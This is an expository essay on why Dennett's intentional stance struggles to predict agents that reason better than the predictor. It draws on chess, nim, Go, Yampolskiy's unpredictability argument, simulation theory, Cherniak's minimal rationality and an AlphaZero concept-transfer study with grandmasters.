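# Limits of the intentional stance for predicting agents more rational than the predictor

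## How the intentional stance produces a prediction

The intentional stance is a method for predicting what a person, an animal or a machine will do. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, ascribes beliefs and goals to it, and predicts that it will do what an agent with those beliefs and goals ought to do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the method under this name in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He did not claim to have invented the practice, since people constantly predict each other this way, mostly without noticing. He described it as a strategy that one can choose to adopt, but whose assumptions may turn out false and which other strategies sometimes outperform.

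The predictor must also do some of the agent's reasoning herself to work out what the agent ought to do, and the agent may be better at it than she is. Understanding what goes wrong in that case requires knowing how the intentional stance normally works.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's main example is a person playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. If she knows the program, she can work out the move by following the instructions herself. In what Dennett calls the design stance, one predicts a system's behavior from its design, assuming that it works as designed. The player does not need to know what the machine is made of. In *True Believers* (1981), a later and fuller account of the method, Dennett gives the everyday example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at the outside, without knowing whether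 a spring or a battery drives it.

If the clock is filled with liquid helium, however, its design is no longer much of a guide to what it will do. The predictor then needs the physical stance, which predicts a system's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, one could also predict the chess computer's reply this way, by tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits. In practice, there are far too many variables. Only imaginary beings, such as the Martian super-physicists in a thought experiment Dennett discusses, could predict people or computers like this. The physical stance is therefore mostly useful for predicting simple breakdowns, such as an unplugged chess computer failing to move.

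In 1971 Dennett judged that the best chess programs were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. A player facing such a program can still use the intentional stance, which means finding the program's best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expecting the program to make it. She doesn't need to read any of the program's code, but she has to assume that the program works as designed and also that the design is good. The design stance requires only the first assumption. Her prediction can therefore fail even when nothing has broken, because the program has a weakness she didn't know about.

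The predictor does not have to settle whether the machine really believes or wants anything. Dennett argued in 1971 that she could speak of the machine's information store and goal specifications instead, and reach the same predictions by the same calculation. She can also switch stances, using the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

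### The four steps

In *True Believers*, Dennett sets out the procedure in an order that anyone can follow:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which goals it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Work out which action those beliefs and goals support, and predict that action.

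The steps about beliefs and goals use the word "ought" because the predictor cannot directly observe what the agent believes and wants. She starts instead from what an agent in that position would be expected to pick up. Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to ascribe all the truths that the agent's experience has made available and that bear on its interests. If a man stood by, awake and with his eyes open, while someone loaded a gun, others will assume he believes the gun is loaded, and they will need a very good explanation to accept that he did not know. The rule leaves out truths that do not bear on his interests. He could easily have counted how many people in the room wore glasses, but no one would ascribe to him a belief about the number unless he had some reason to care.

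Dennett admits the rule is rough. It ascribes somewhat too many beliefs, because people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs altogether. He treats a false belief as a special case whose origin must be explained separately, mostly by citing other beliefs that are true. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because he correctly believes that a clever friend told it to him.

The predictor ascribes goals in much the same way, starting with basic ones such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adding whatever the agent believes to be the best means to them. Self-destructive or bizarre goals need a special explanation, as false beliefs do. Speech lets the predictor ascribe much more specific desires. A waiter who has taken a stranger's order can ascribe a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelet with half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, which no one could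 have guessed without being told.

Dennett's mouse is the easiest example of all four steps. The mouse can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on its left and a piece of cheese at another on its right. The predictor decides to treat the mouse as rational, which here means only that it will act sensibly on what it sees. It has a clear view, so it ought to believe that there is a cat to the left and cheese to the right. It is a mouse, so it ought to want to eat and to avoid cats. Only going right serves these goals, so the predictor expects the mouse to go right. The predictor needs no maze experiments, neurology or knowledge of how this particular mouse grew up.

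The last step took no effort in this case because one option was obviously better on every count.

The intentional stance bases its predictions on what the agent believes, whether or not it is true. Dennett gives the example of a man trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures. Suppose experimenters then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two lines distort how long the lines look. The intentional stance predicts that he will press the button under the line that looks longer to him. This is more plausible than what follows from a theory on which he simply learned to pick out the longer object, which implies that the illusion cannot fool him.

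### What "rational" means

For Dennett, a rational action is the available action that best serves the agent's goals, given its information. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of "rational", which can mean calm, sensible or having reasonable aims. To apply Dennett's standard, the predictor has to specify the agent's goals, constraints and information. The chess computer's goals are checkmate and the lesser aims that lead towards it, such as winning pieces and defending its own, each suitably weighted. Its constraints are the rules and the position. Its information is everything available to it about the game, including any misinformation.

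Small changes in the information an agent is assumed to have can change the prediction. Dennett notes that his prediction of the computer's reply may depend on whether he thinks it has information about him, for instance that he cannot see four moves ahead or has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. If it does, its best move may be a trap that would be wasted against a master.

Information also rarely settles what will happen, so the predictor needs some way of ranking actions whose results are uncertain. The usual answer is expected value. As the survey *Decision Theory* lays out the calculation, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by the probability that it will occur, and adds up the results. The rational choice is an action with the highest total. (Decision theorists normally write "expected utility", where utility is a number that measures how good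 an outcome is for the agent by its own lights.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the walker values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk with an umbrella at 8, a rainy walk with an umbrella at 6 and a rainy walk without one at 0. If she thinks the chance of rain is 30%, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, and leaving it has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should take it. If she thinks the chance is 20%, taking it has an expected value of 7.6 and leaving it has 8, so she should leave it. Someone who wants to predict her choice has to use her estimate of the chance of rain, even if he has seen a better forecast.

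Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but philosophers dispute whether it covers every rational preference. A companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists aversion to risk and imprecise probabilities among the difficulties. Dennett did not tie the intentional stance to this or any other formula. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) says that Dennett hoped for a general theory of rationality closely related to decision theory, game theory and the logic of knowledge. In the meantime he relied on rough principles and common sense, which is enough for cases like the mice and umbrellas.

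### Why the method has to assume rationality

An agent's information includes the consequences of the facts it has observed, as well as the facts themselves. Logical omniscience is the idealised ability to know every consequence of what one already believes. No real agent has it, and one of Stich's examples shows how far short of it a competent person can fall. Oscar is an engineer whose job is to halt factory operations that might cause an explosion. One day he lets an operation go ahead and there is an explosion. The data on his desk logically entailed an equation that any competent safety engineer would have recognised as a sign of trouble. But no one could have derived the equation at the time, because the derivation needed a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved six months later. A logically omniscient Oscar would have believed the equation as soon as he had the data, but it would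 be unfair to blame the real Oscar for missing it.

Dennett nevertheless has the predictor start by assuming an ideal agent, one that believes everything its beliefs imply and holds no contradictory beliefs. She then revises this assumption downward as the circumstances require. She only needs the agent to reach the few implications that matter to its situation, so the assumption is less extreme than it sounds. For example, a mouse that believes "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" has to conclude that it had better not go left, but it doesn't have to be able to prove anything in geometry.

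Dennett argues in *Intentional Systems* that ascribing beliefs and goals to an agent yields no prediction unless the predictor also assumes that the agent is rational. Suppose that a mouse believes there is a cat to the left and wants very much to avoid it, but the predictor may not assume that the mouse puts the two together. The mouse might then walk up to the cat, sit still or walk in circles. The belief and the goal are compatible with all of these actions, so they give the predictor no reason to expect one over another.

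This also explains what people do when a prediction fails. According to Dennett, they first look for a mistake in the beliefs or goals they ascribed (he must not have heard, or perhaps he does not know English). They question the agent's rationality only if no such correction works. If predictions keep failing, the predictor has to add more and more exceptions to the assumption that the agent reasons well. Eventually she stops assuming rationality and predicts from the agent's observed patterns of response, which is a kind of design stance.

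Stich thinks this gets ordinary practice wrong. When a boy at a lemonade stand hands him the wrong change, Stich first supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat. That seems right, and it counts against Dennett's account of which explanation people try first. But Stich can make this allowance easily only because he can do the sum himself, and so can see that the boy got it wrong and by how much. Revising downward from perfect rationality helps with agents who reason worse than that standard, but it doesn't help a predictor who cannot tell what the standard requires.

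### Exact and coarse predictions

The intentional stance can produce exact or coarse predictions. An exact prediction specifies the action the agent will choose, such as a particular chess move. A coarse prediction specifies something broader, such as who will win, which options the agent will avoid or which resource it will try to get. Dennett grants that the stance will often leave a chess player with several plausible replies to consider, and that it cannot predict every purchase a stock trader makes.

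Even an exact prediction covers only what the agent does, not how its muscles move. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. If someone then moves the bar an inch further away, anyone will expect the mouse to take a fifth step rather than stop after four and jab at the empty air.

Dennett regards the intentional stance's lack of detail as a strength, because it lets the predictor chain coarse predictions over long periods. He imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Nothing like this has ever happened, but much of what would follow is easy to predict. The President would confer with the Cabinet and suspend the Secretary during the investigation. There would be a news conference, and journalists would report on it. Readers of the editorials would send in letters,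 though no one could predict the wording of any of them.

In the examples so far, the predictor could complete every step of the prediction. Dennett offers to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. The bet is safe, but he had to know the answer himself to make it. If he asked the same mathematicians to solve a problem that they can solve and he cannot, they would still be rational, understand the question and want to get it right, but he could not predict their answer.

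Chess, Dennett's starting example, is also the obvious real case of an agent more rational than its predictor. He remarked in passing in 1971 that the computer might be better than he was at finding the best move. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* counts Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an intentional system on the same terms as before. An opponent of Deep Blue can easily ascribe a goal to it and can see the position on the board, but has trouble working out the best move from there. This raises the question of what the intentional stance can still predict when the predictor cannot take that last step.

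## Why the method stalls when the predictor cannot work out the rational action

Dennett mentions the difficulty in the same pages that introduce the intentional stance. He lists three reasons why he might fail to predict the chess computer's reply: he may be unable to tell what information and goals the computer has, the information and goals may not single out one best move, or he may be "not so good as the computer is at generating an optimal move". He calls such predictions very precarious, but says they come true often enough to be useful because program designers are skilled. He does not dwell on the point, perhaps because strong players could still beat every chess program in 1971.

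Any predictor would have trouble if the agent's goal were unknown or if two moves were equally good. A predictor who is outplayed at chess has a different problem, because a stronger player could work out the agent's move from the same beliefs and goals.

### Four things a predictor can lack

A predictor can fall short of an agent in information, computation, methods or time, and each shortage has a different remedy.

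Suppose a man who knows the combination of a safe wants to open it. An onlooker can predict that he will dial the combination, but however hard she thinks, she can't predict which digits he will dial unless she knows them too. Strictly speaking, the man is not more rational than she is, since Dennett defines rational action relative to the agent's information. Her prediction fails when she ascribes beliefs to him, because she can only spell out the truths that she knows herself.

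In chess, both sides can see the whole board and know all the rules. A simple way to find the best move is to follow every line of play to its end and work backwards, but the predictor cannot do that much computation. If each player has thirty legal moves at every turn, looking ahead three moves by each side already means checking 729 million lines.

The game of nim shows how lacking a method can keep a predictor from working out the rational move. Players take turns removing any number of objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose there are heaps of three, four and five. A newcomer would have to try many sequences of moves to find a good one. Someone who knows the method writes the three numbers in binary, as 011, 100 and 101, and looks for a move that leaves an even number of ones in every column. Only the middle column has an odd number, so the only winning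 move is to take two objects from the heap of three. A child who knows this rule can predict the winning move of the best possible player.

Extra computing power could replace the trick in such a small game, but it can't always do so in practice. Oscar, the safety engineer in Stich's example, was stuck until someone proved the theorem he needed. A predictor may also lack both facts and methods. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) discusses this in *Unpredictability of AI* as cognitive uncontainability, meaning that a predictor cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind. In a strong form, the agent uses facts unknown to the predictor to form strategies that the predictor would not recognise as successful even if she thought of them. Yampolskiy quotes a passage noting that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do,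 although both were the same species.

Time matters because a prediction has to be made before the action. Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, imagine that Stich wants to predict what Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789. Stich has the information and skill to do the sum with a pencil and get 1,368, but if Nichols can do it in his head in two seconds, Stich will finish too late. Similarly, a chess player who needs an hour to find a certain move can predict an opponent who takes a day over it, but not one who replies at once.

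### Why the usual correction does not help

Dennett's rule of revising downward from perfect rationality only works if the predictor can spot the agent's flaws. To recognise a flaw in a chess program's play, she has to know that a better move was available. She needs the same kind of knowledge to use the flaw in later predictions. If a boy adding up prices always forgets to carry the one, a customer can predict his next wrong total, but only by working out the right total and subtracting ten.

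Suppose a player expects a program to capture an undefended pawn, but it moves a rook to a square where the rook seems to do nothing. Following Dennett's order of repair, she first asks whether she was wrong about the program's information or goals, and then whether it reasons badly. Neither revision allows for the possibility that the program found the best move and she did not. If she concludes that it plays weakly, she will expect more weak moves and predict its play less accurately.

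A player who misjudges a stronger program's move may realise her mistake twenty moves later, when she is losing. She then has good reason to raise her opinion of the program, but she still can't work out what it will play next. A predictor can work out the right answer and adjust it for a weaker reasoner's mistakes, but when the reasoner is stronger than she is, she learns only that her own answer is often wrong.

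Dennett's fallback, the design stance, does not help much either, because strong chess programs are so complex. A player can still study a program's past games and notice habits, such as a willingness to give up pawns for an attack. Knowing these habits may improve her guesses, but she cannot tell from them whether an attack works in the current position.

### Whether predicting every move means playing every move

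The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met a version of the problem early in his career. He had published a story called "Bookworm, Run!" and wanted to write a sequel about the first human being with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can easily write that a character is brilliant, but she has to think up the brilliant plan herself. (She does have some advantages over a predictor. She can spend a month on a plan that her character forms in a second, and she can arrange the facts of the story so that it works.)

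Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI and mathematics, recounts the episode and generalizes from it. Anyone who could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. So people who play worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, cannot predict all its moves. The article calls this Vinge's principle and adds that the programmers could still be confident about the outcome of the moves.

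Yampolskiy turns the same thought into a proof by contradiction. The claim he wants to prove is that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. The proof has four lines:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
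3. Then she is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The opening supposition has to mean that the predictor can predict all the decisions. Otherwise the second line wouldn't follow, since predicting a few of Deep Blue's moves doesn't enable anyone to play like Deep Blue. Refuting the supposition therefore proves only that she will get at least one decision wrong. She might predict thirty-nine of Deep Blue's forty moves and lose because of the other one. Yampolskiy's wording is mostly consistent with this. He writes that a lower intelligence cannot predict "all decisions" of a higher one, and he accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. That may often be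 true, but the proof doesn't show it, or show how many decisions will be unpredictable or which ones.

Some decisions are easy to predict no matter who makes them. In *True Believers*, Dennett makes an exception for "forced" moves, where one move is clearly best, usually because the alternatives are even worse. If Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it with certainty.

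In chess, it is reasonable to infer that a predictor who can predict an agent's decisions could make the same decisions herself. She must be able to predict them in any position she might reach in her own game, before her clock runs out, but the supposition that she can predict the agent's decisions can be read as including this.

It is less clear that someone who can predict a chess program's every move must be as smart as the program. Suppose a beginner has a copy of the program, and the program makes no random choices. If she gives the copy the same position and the same amount of computation as the original, it will produce the same move. She can then predict every move, and could win games by playing the copy's moves, but she is still a beginner because the copy did the reasoning. Someone could reply that she and the copy together are as smart as the program. This saves the inference,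 but the proof then rules out prediction only by someone who relies on her own reasoning, not by a person with a computer. In practice, the copy also gives no advance warning unless it runs faster than the original or starts earlier.

Predictors can also look up the rational action in a record of solved positions. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess endings with very few pieces and stored it in tables. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* presents the best play from one position that takes 243 moves to win. A person with such a table can find the best move without knowing why it is best. If the table lists several equally good moves, she still won't know which one the agent will choose.

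The last line of the proof depends on the word "smarter", which must be defined relative to a domain. Deep Blue was better than Kasparov only at chess. An agent could surpass every human in science and strategy and still be no better at nim than a child who knows the binary rule, because no one can improve on perfect play. Faced with heaps of three, four and five, a superintelligence that wants to win will take two from the heap of three. Arbital notes that the principle may break down in very simple, closed domains where people already know the optimal play. The agent therefore needs to be better than the predictor only at the kind of decision in question. Yampolskiy quotes another passage, in which a program is less capable than people overall but surprises them because it searches a part of the domain that they find hard to handle.

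Yampolskiy also appeals to results in computer science such as Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in some specified way, such as producing a particular output. This limits prediction, but it has little to do with the predictor being less rational than the program, since it applies to simple programs as well as intelligent ones. Particular programs can still be predictable. If a chess program always moves within three minutes, anyone with a copy can find out its move by running it for three minutes.

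The proof therefore supports only the claim that a predictor who relies on her own reasoning cannot predict every choice of an agent that is better than she is at making that kind of choice. This is a narrower claim than the proof seems to support, but it still means that a chess player who relies on her own reasoning cannot predict all of Deep Blue's moves.

### Predicting thoughts by thinking about the same things

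It isn't obvious that a predictor has to rely on her own reasoning about chess. She might instead have a theory of how chess players think, much as a doctor can apply a theory of hearts without using her own heart. Many philosophers and psychologists have held that people predict each other this way, by applying a mostly unconscious theory of how beliefs and desires interact. This view is called the theory theory. According to its rival, the simulation theory, people use their own minds as a model for other people's.

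The Cambridge philosopher Jane Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, defends a version of simulation that explains why the predictor's own ability matters. She argues that the ability to think about thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about whatever the thoughts concern, and does not require a separate body of knowledge. To predict what someone will conclude about bank rates, a person has to think about bank rates. Heal later called this "co-cognition".

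Heal allows that people know some general truths about minds, for instance that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she doubts that they have a theory detailed enough to predict what a particular set of beliefs will lead to, given a particular desire. To find that out, they have to consider the same thoughts and work through the implications themselves. She points out that a theory capable of these predictions would have to explain how people take account of background knowledge and exceptions, which researchers have found very hard to describe. It would be remarkable if everyone had mastered such a theory in early childhood.

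If Heal is right, the predictor's difficulty with a better reasoner follows from how people normally predict. She can know from general psychology that a chess champion wants to win and will choose a move he thinks is good. To predict the particular move, she has to think about the position herself, and her own ability limits how well she can do that. This also explains the asymmetry in Dennett's correction. She can leave out a fact that the other person has not heard, or stop her analysis two moves early because he never looks further, but she can't extend it beyond her own understanding.

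Heal limits her claim to ordinary people in ordinary life, and leaves open whether someone might predict thoughts in another way. Nichols and Stich give an example of how this could work. Jack is an atheist who knows nothing about Pam's New Age religion. He learns that Pam believes that Sam's karma "has been prigilated to his nsisim", that Sam's kong has been "debinating" him from a hostile bekong, and that the bekong is trying to undermine Sam's Clear. Asked whether Pam also thinks that Sam will lose his Clear, Jack has no idea. Then he learns four more of her beliefs:

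- Someone whose karma has been prigilated to their nsisim is no longer karmafied.
- Kongs do not debinate people who are not karmafied.
- Only a kong can debinate people in Sam's group.
- Hostile bekongs succeed against anyone who is not debinated.

Jack can now work out that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear, although he does not understand the sentences. In a second version, he does not understand the logical connectives either, and knows only that believers who accept a sentence of one shape for more than three days come to accept a sentence of another shape.

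These examples show that one can predict a thought without being able to think it. But someone had to give Jack the premises or rules that take the believer from one thought to the next, and he had to be able to apply them. For a chess program, the equivalent is its code. Jack needs only a few steps, whereas a person following Deep Blue's code by hand would never finish, despite having all the rules. Explicit rules can thus make up for missing concepts, but not for a shortage of computation.

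Nichols and Stich accept a weaker form of Heal's thesis, that people usually rely on co-cognition and could not manage everyday life without it. They think this is too obvious for anyone to deny. But they dispute her explanation that co-cognition works because people's thoughts tend to follow real connections between things. They reply that two people who share a completely false religion can predict each other's religious conclusions well. The two need to reason alike, whether or not they reason correctly. Likewise, a predictor can make no mistakes in her own reasoning and still be wrong about an agent who reasons further.

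### Perfect rationality is out of reach for the agent too

No real agent is ideally rational, though so far we have treated the better reasoner as an ideal one whose choices the predictor cannot work out. In *True Believers*, Dennett sets aside the "knotty problems" that arise when an agent's powers of inference are limited, and refers readers to the philosopher Christopher Cherniak.

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argues that ideal rationality is the wrong standard for predicting anyone. He defines an ideally rational agent as one that would undertake every action that, according to its beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires. Human beings cannot do this because their cognitive capacities and time have fixed limits, a condition he calls the "finitary predicament." More intelligence does not remove the predicament. Cherniak says a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy,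 and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would still be in it.

The demands grow quickly. If an agent's beliefs are built out of a hundred independent yes-or-no claims, and it checks whether they are consistent by trying every combination of true and false, it has 2^100 combinations to check, or about 10^30. At a billion a second, the check could take about 40 trillion years.

Cleverer methods often do far better than this, and no one has proved that a fast method for every case is impossible. P is the class of problems that computers can solve in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check that quickly. If P is smaller than NP, no method is fast in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the claim that P is smaller than NP as a famous open conjecture.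 Cherniak's general point doesn't depend on it, since any set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences and no finite agent can infer them all.

Cherniak also rejects the opposite extreme, a theory that requires no rationality. On that theory, a person believes whatever he would agree to when asked, and he need not draw conclusions from it or act on it. This gives no predictions, for the reason Dennett's mouse illustrates. He concludes that people must be using a standard in between. An agent with minimal rationality attempts some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that suit its beliefs and desires, and makes some of the useful inferences. It must also avoid too many unsuitable actions, because otherwise a creature that acted at random would eventually qualify.

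Minimal rationality explains how people can predict forgetful and careless agents. Cherniak's example comes from Sherlock Holmes, who wants to know where a woman has hidden a photograph. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", then watches where she runs to rescue it. Anyone can see that she is likely to run to the photograph, but, as Cherniak remarks, not everyone would have come up with the plan. Watson could have predicted her reaction, but he could hardly have predicted Holmes's plan, even though he knew exactly what Holmes wanted.

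Cherniak's condition does not help Watson predict Holmes, because it requires only that an agent make some useful inferences, not any particular ones. A predictor has a rough sense of which inferences other people find easy, since she finds them easy herself, but a different kind of mind may find other inferences easy. *The Universality of Logic* argues against Cherniak that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities. If so, a predictor can rely on those abilities in any rational agent. But they cover simple inferences she can already follow, so they don't help her predict the inferences that a better reasoner can make and she can't.

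In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that computing a perfect strategy for chess on an n-by-n board takes time that grows exponentially with n. The Chess Variant Pages' *Complexity of Large Variants* lists generalised chess as EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any open conjecture, that no polynomial-time method can solve such problems.

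The theorem is about what happens as the board grows, so it does not strictly apply to the ordinary eight-by-eight board. That game has a finite number of positions, and in principle a gigantic table could list the best move in each. According to *Solving chess*, an optimal strategy must exist, but nobody has found it, and perfect play is known only for some endings. The number of possible moves does not prove that the strategy is hard to find. Fraenkel points out in a later article that nim games of moderate size have more moves than chess and a very easy winning strategy, and he asks whether chess has one too. His theorem with Lichtenstein rules out a quick method that works for boards of every size, but it leaves open the bare possibility of a shortcut that works only on the ordinary one.

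Deep Blue also had difficulty finding perfect moves, because it had only a few minutes for each one. It could win without them as long as it found better moves than its opponents did. A predictor with a table of the best move in every position would therefore still mispredict Deep Blue sometimes, because she would not know when it was going to miss the best move.

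## Ruling options out when the choice itself cannot be predicted

A chess player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can often still rule some moves out. She lists the legal moves, discards those that would plainly harm the program's position, and spreads her expectations over the rest. She can make this coarse prediction without playing as well as the program does.

Dennett defends the intentional stance on the grounds that it can rule options out even when it can't predict the choice itself. He estimates that of the many legal moves in an ordinary chess position, "perhaps half a dozen" are worth considering. A predictor who can't tell which of those the player will choose has still ruled out most of the legal moves. He makes a similar point about people. An observer may be very confident that a stock trader will not buy utilities today, though no one can foresee exactly what he will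 buy and sell. It may also be clear that a politician will side with the unions against his party, even if no one can foresee the exact words of his speech.

Ruling out a move takes less work than finding the best one, because a player only has to find one better move instead of comparing all the serious candidates. Suppose a pawn is attacking a chess program's queen, and the program would apparently get nothing in return for losing it. A beginner can see several squares where the queen would be safe. He doesn't know which is best, but he has good reason to expect the program to move the queen.

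### How much exclusion is worth

Information theory can measure what the predictor gains. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely outcomes, such as those of a fair coin toss. If a position has 32 legal moves and she considers them all equally likely, her uncertainty is log₂ 32 = 5 bits, because five yes-or-no questions that each halve the list would identify the move. If she narrows the list to six equally likely moves, her uncertainty falls to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. When a move is forced, only one candidate is left and her uncertainty is zero.

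Narrowing the list to six therefore removes almost half of her uncertainty, although she will still guess the wrong move five times out of six.

The figure of 2.6 bits assumes that the program will never play any of the other 26 moves. A more careful predictor might give each of the six good-looking moves a 15% chance, for a total of 90%, and split the remaining 10% evenly among the others, at about 0.4% each. The surprise of each move is the logarithm of one divided by its probability, and the predictor's uncertainty is the average surprise, weighted by probability. Here it is about 3.3 bits.

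With the same figures, her surprise is 2.7 bits if the program plays one of her six moves and 8.0 bits if it plays a move she discarded. Someone who knew only the rules and treated all 32 moves as equally likely would be surprised by 5 bits every time. If the program plays one of her six moves less than about 57% of the time, her knowledge of chess makes her predictions worse on average than his. If she had given the discarded moves no chance, her surprise at seeing one played would be infinite.

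She should easily do better than 57% against an opponent of her own strength, but she has to learn from experience how often her six moves include the one a much stronger opponent plays.

### Options that only look bad

Dennett's half a dozen moves each have something to be said for them, but the predictor has to work out what that is. If she misses the reason for a good move, she will rule it out. The same could happen with Dennett's trader. An observer who correctly believes that the trader expects utility shares to fall may rule out his buying any, but a shrewd trader might buy a few to hide that he is about to sell a great many.

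The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, in the middle of an empty area. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) recounts that the move felt like a mistake to the announcers and to many Go players in the room. AlphaGo won the game and the match, four games to one. Google DeepMind now describes the move as pivotal.

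According to Google, the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 was 1 in 10,000. *Go wins for Google AI program* (Banks, 2016) notes that a Go player typically has about 200 moves to choose from. Someone who knew only the rules would therefore have given the move a chance of about 1 in 200 and been surprised by 7.6 bits, compared with 13.3 bits for someone who expected AlphaGo to play like a human.

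This comparison is about a single move, which people remember because it was so unusual. It shows that a strong player's choice can lie far outside an expert's shortlist, but not how often this happens. Over a whole game, the expert might still predict AlphaGo much better than the man who knows only the rules.

To guard against this kind of mistake, the predictor can separate the options she can prove are bad from those that only look bad to her. In nim, the position with heaps of three, four and five allows twelve moves, and she can use the binary rule to prove that eleven of them lose against correct play. However clever an agent is, it can't win with any of those eleven moves against an opponent who knows the rule. Similarly, if a chess move allows immediate checkmate, the predictor can prove it is bad by finding the mating reply and checking that the king has no way out.

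These proofs hold only if the agent has a better move available and the predictor is right about the agent's goal. An agent that will lose whatever it does may choose any of its losing moves, and a father who wants his daughter to win her first game of chess may allow checkmate on purpose. Neither condition requires the predictor to reason as well as the agent.

When a chess player discards a move, she is usually following a rule of thumb and could not prove that the move is bad. For example, she counts a queen as nine points and a knight and a bishop as six together, so she avoids giving up her queen for those two pieces. Such rules summarise how games between people have usually gone, and they have exceptions.

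*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which the rule about the queen fails. AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers showed the position to a grandmaster, who put White's bishop on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead played the bishop further up the same diagonal, to g5. In the line it calculated, Black attacks the bishop with a pawn move to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the grandmaster's square.

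The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, although White seems to have gained nothing and given Black an extra pawn move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

A good player could easily rule out the bishop move as a waste of time and the queen sacrifice as giving up too much material. Both reasons are sound in most positions, but a stronger player looks for the positions where they fail and steers towards them. A predictor playing against such an opponent will probably meet these exceptions more often than she is used to.

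She should therefore leave some probability on every move that merely looks bad, and more when the agent is stronger. This makes her less likely to be badly wrong, but it also makes her predictions less informative. If she treats every legal move as equally likely, she is back at 5 bits. She can still exclude the moves she can prove are bad, though there may not be many in the middle of a chess game.

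### Learning which options to keep

Schut and colleagues tested whether strong players could learn to find the moves they had been missing. Their experiment also tests whether a predictor can improve her shortlist by studying a better player's choices.

Researchers first searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players might not have. They used positions from its games where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with lines it had examined and rated lower. They then looked for a pattern in its neural network's activity that was stronger along the preferred line.

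The pattern is a list of numbers v, one for each unit in a layer of the network. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activities of those units at the same step of the better and the worse line, v must satisfy v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Many lists can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most entries zero. They called this pattern a concept.

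Many of these concepts were already familiar to human players or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of a concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new examples. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers also dropped 27.1% of the remainder because they were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

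Four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles, then worked on puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. They first looked for the best move on their own. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculated lines, but no verbal explanation. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

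| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the grandmasters matched AlphaZero on 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying its solutions and on 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

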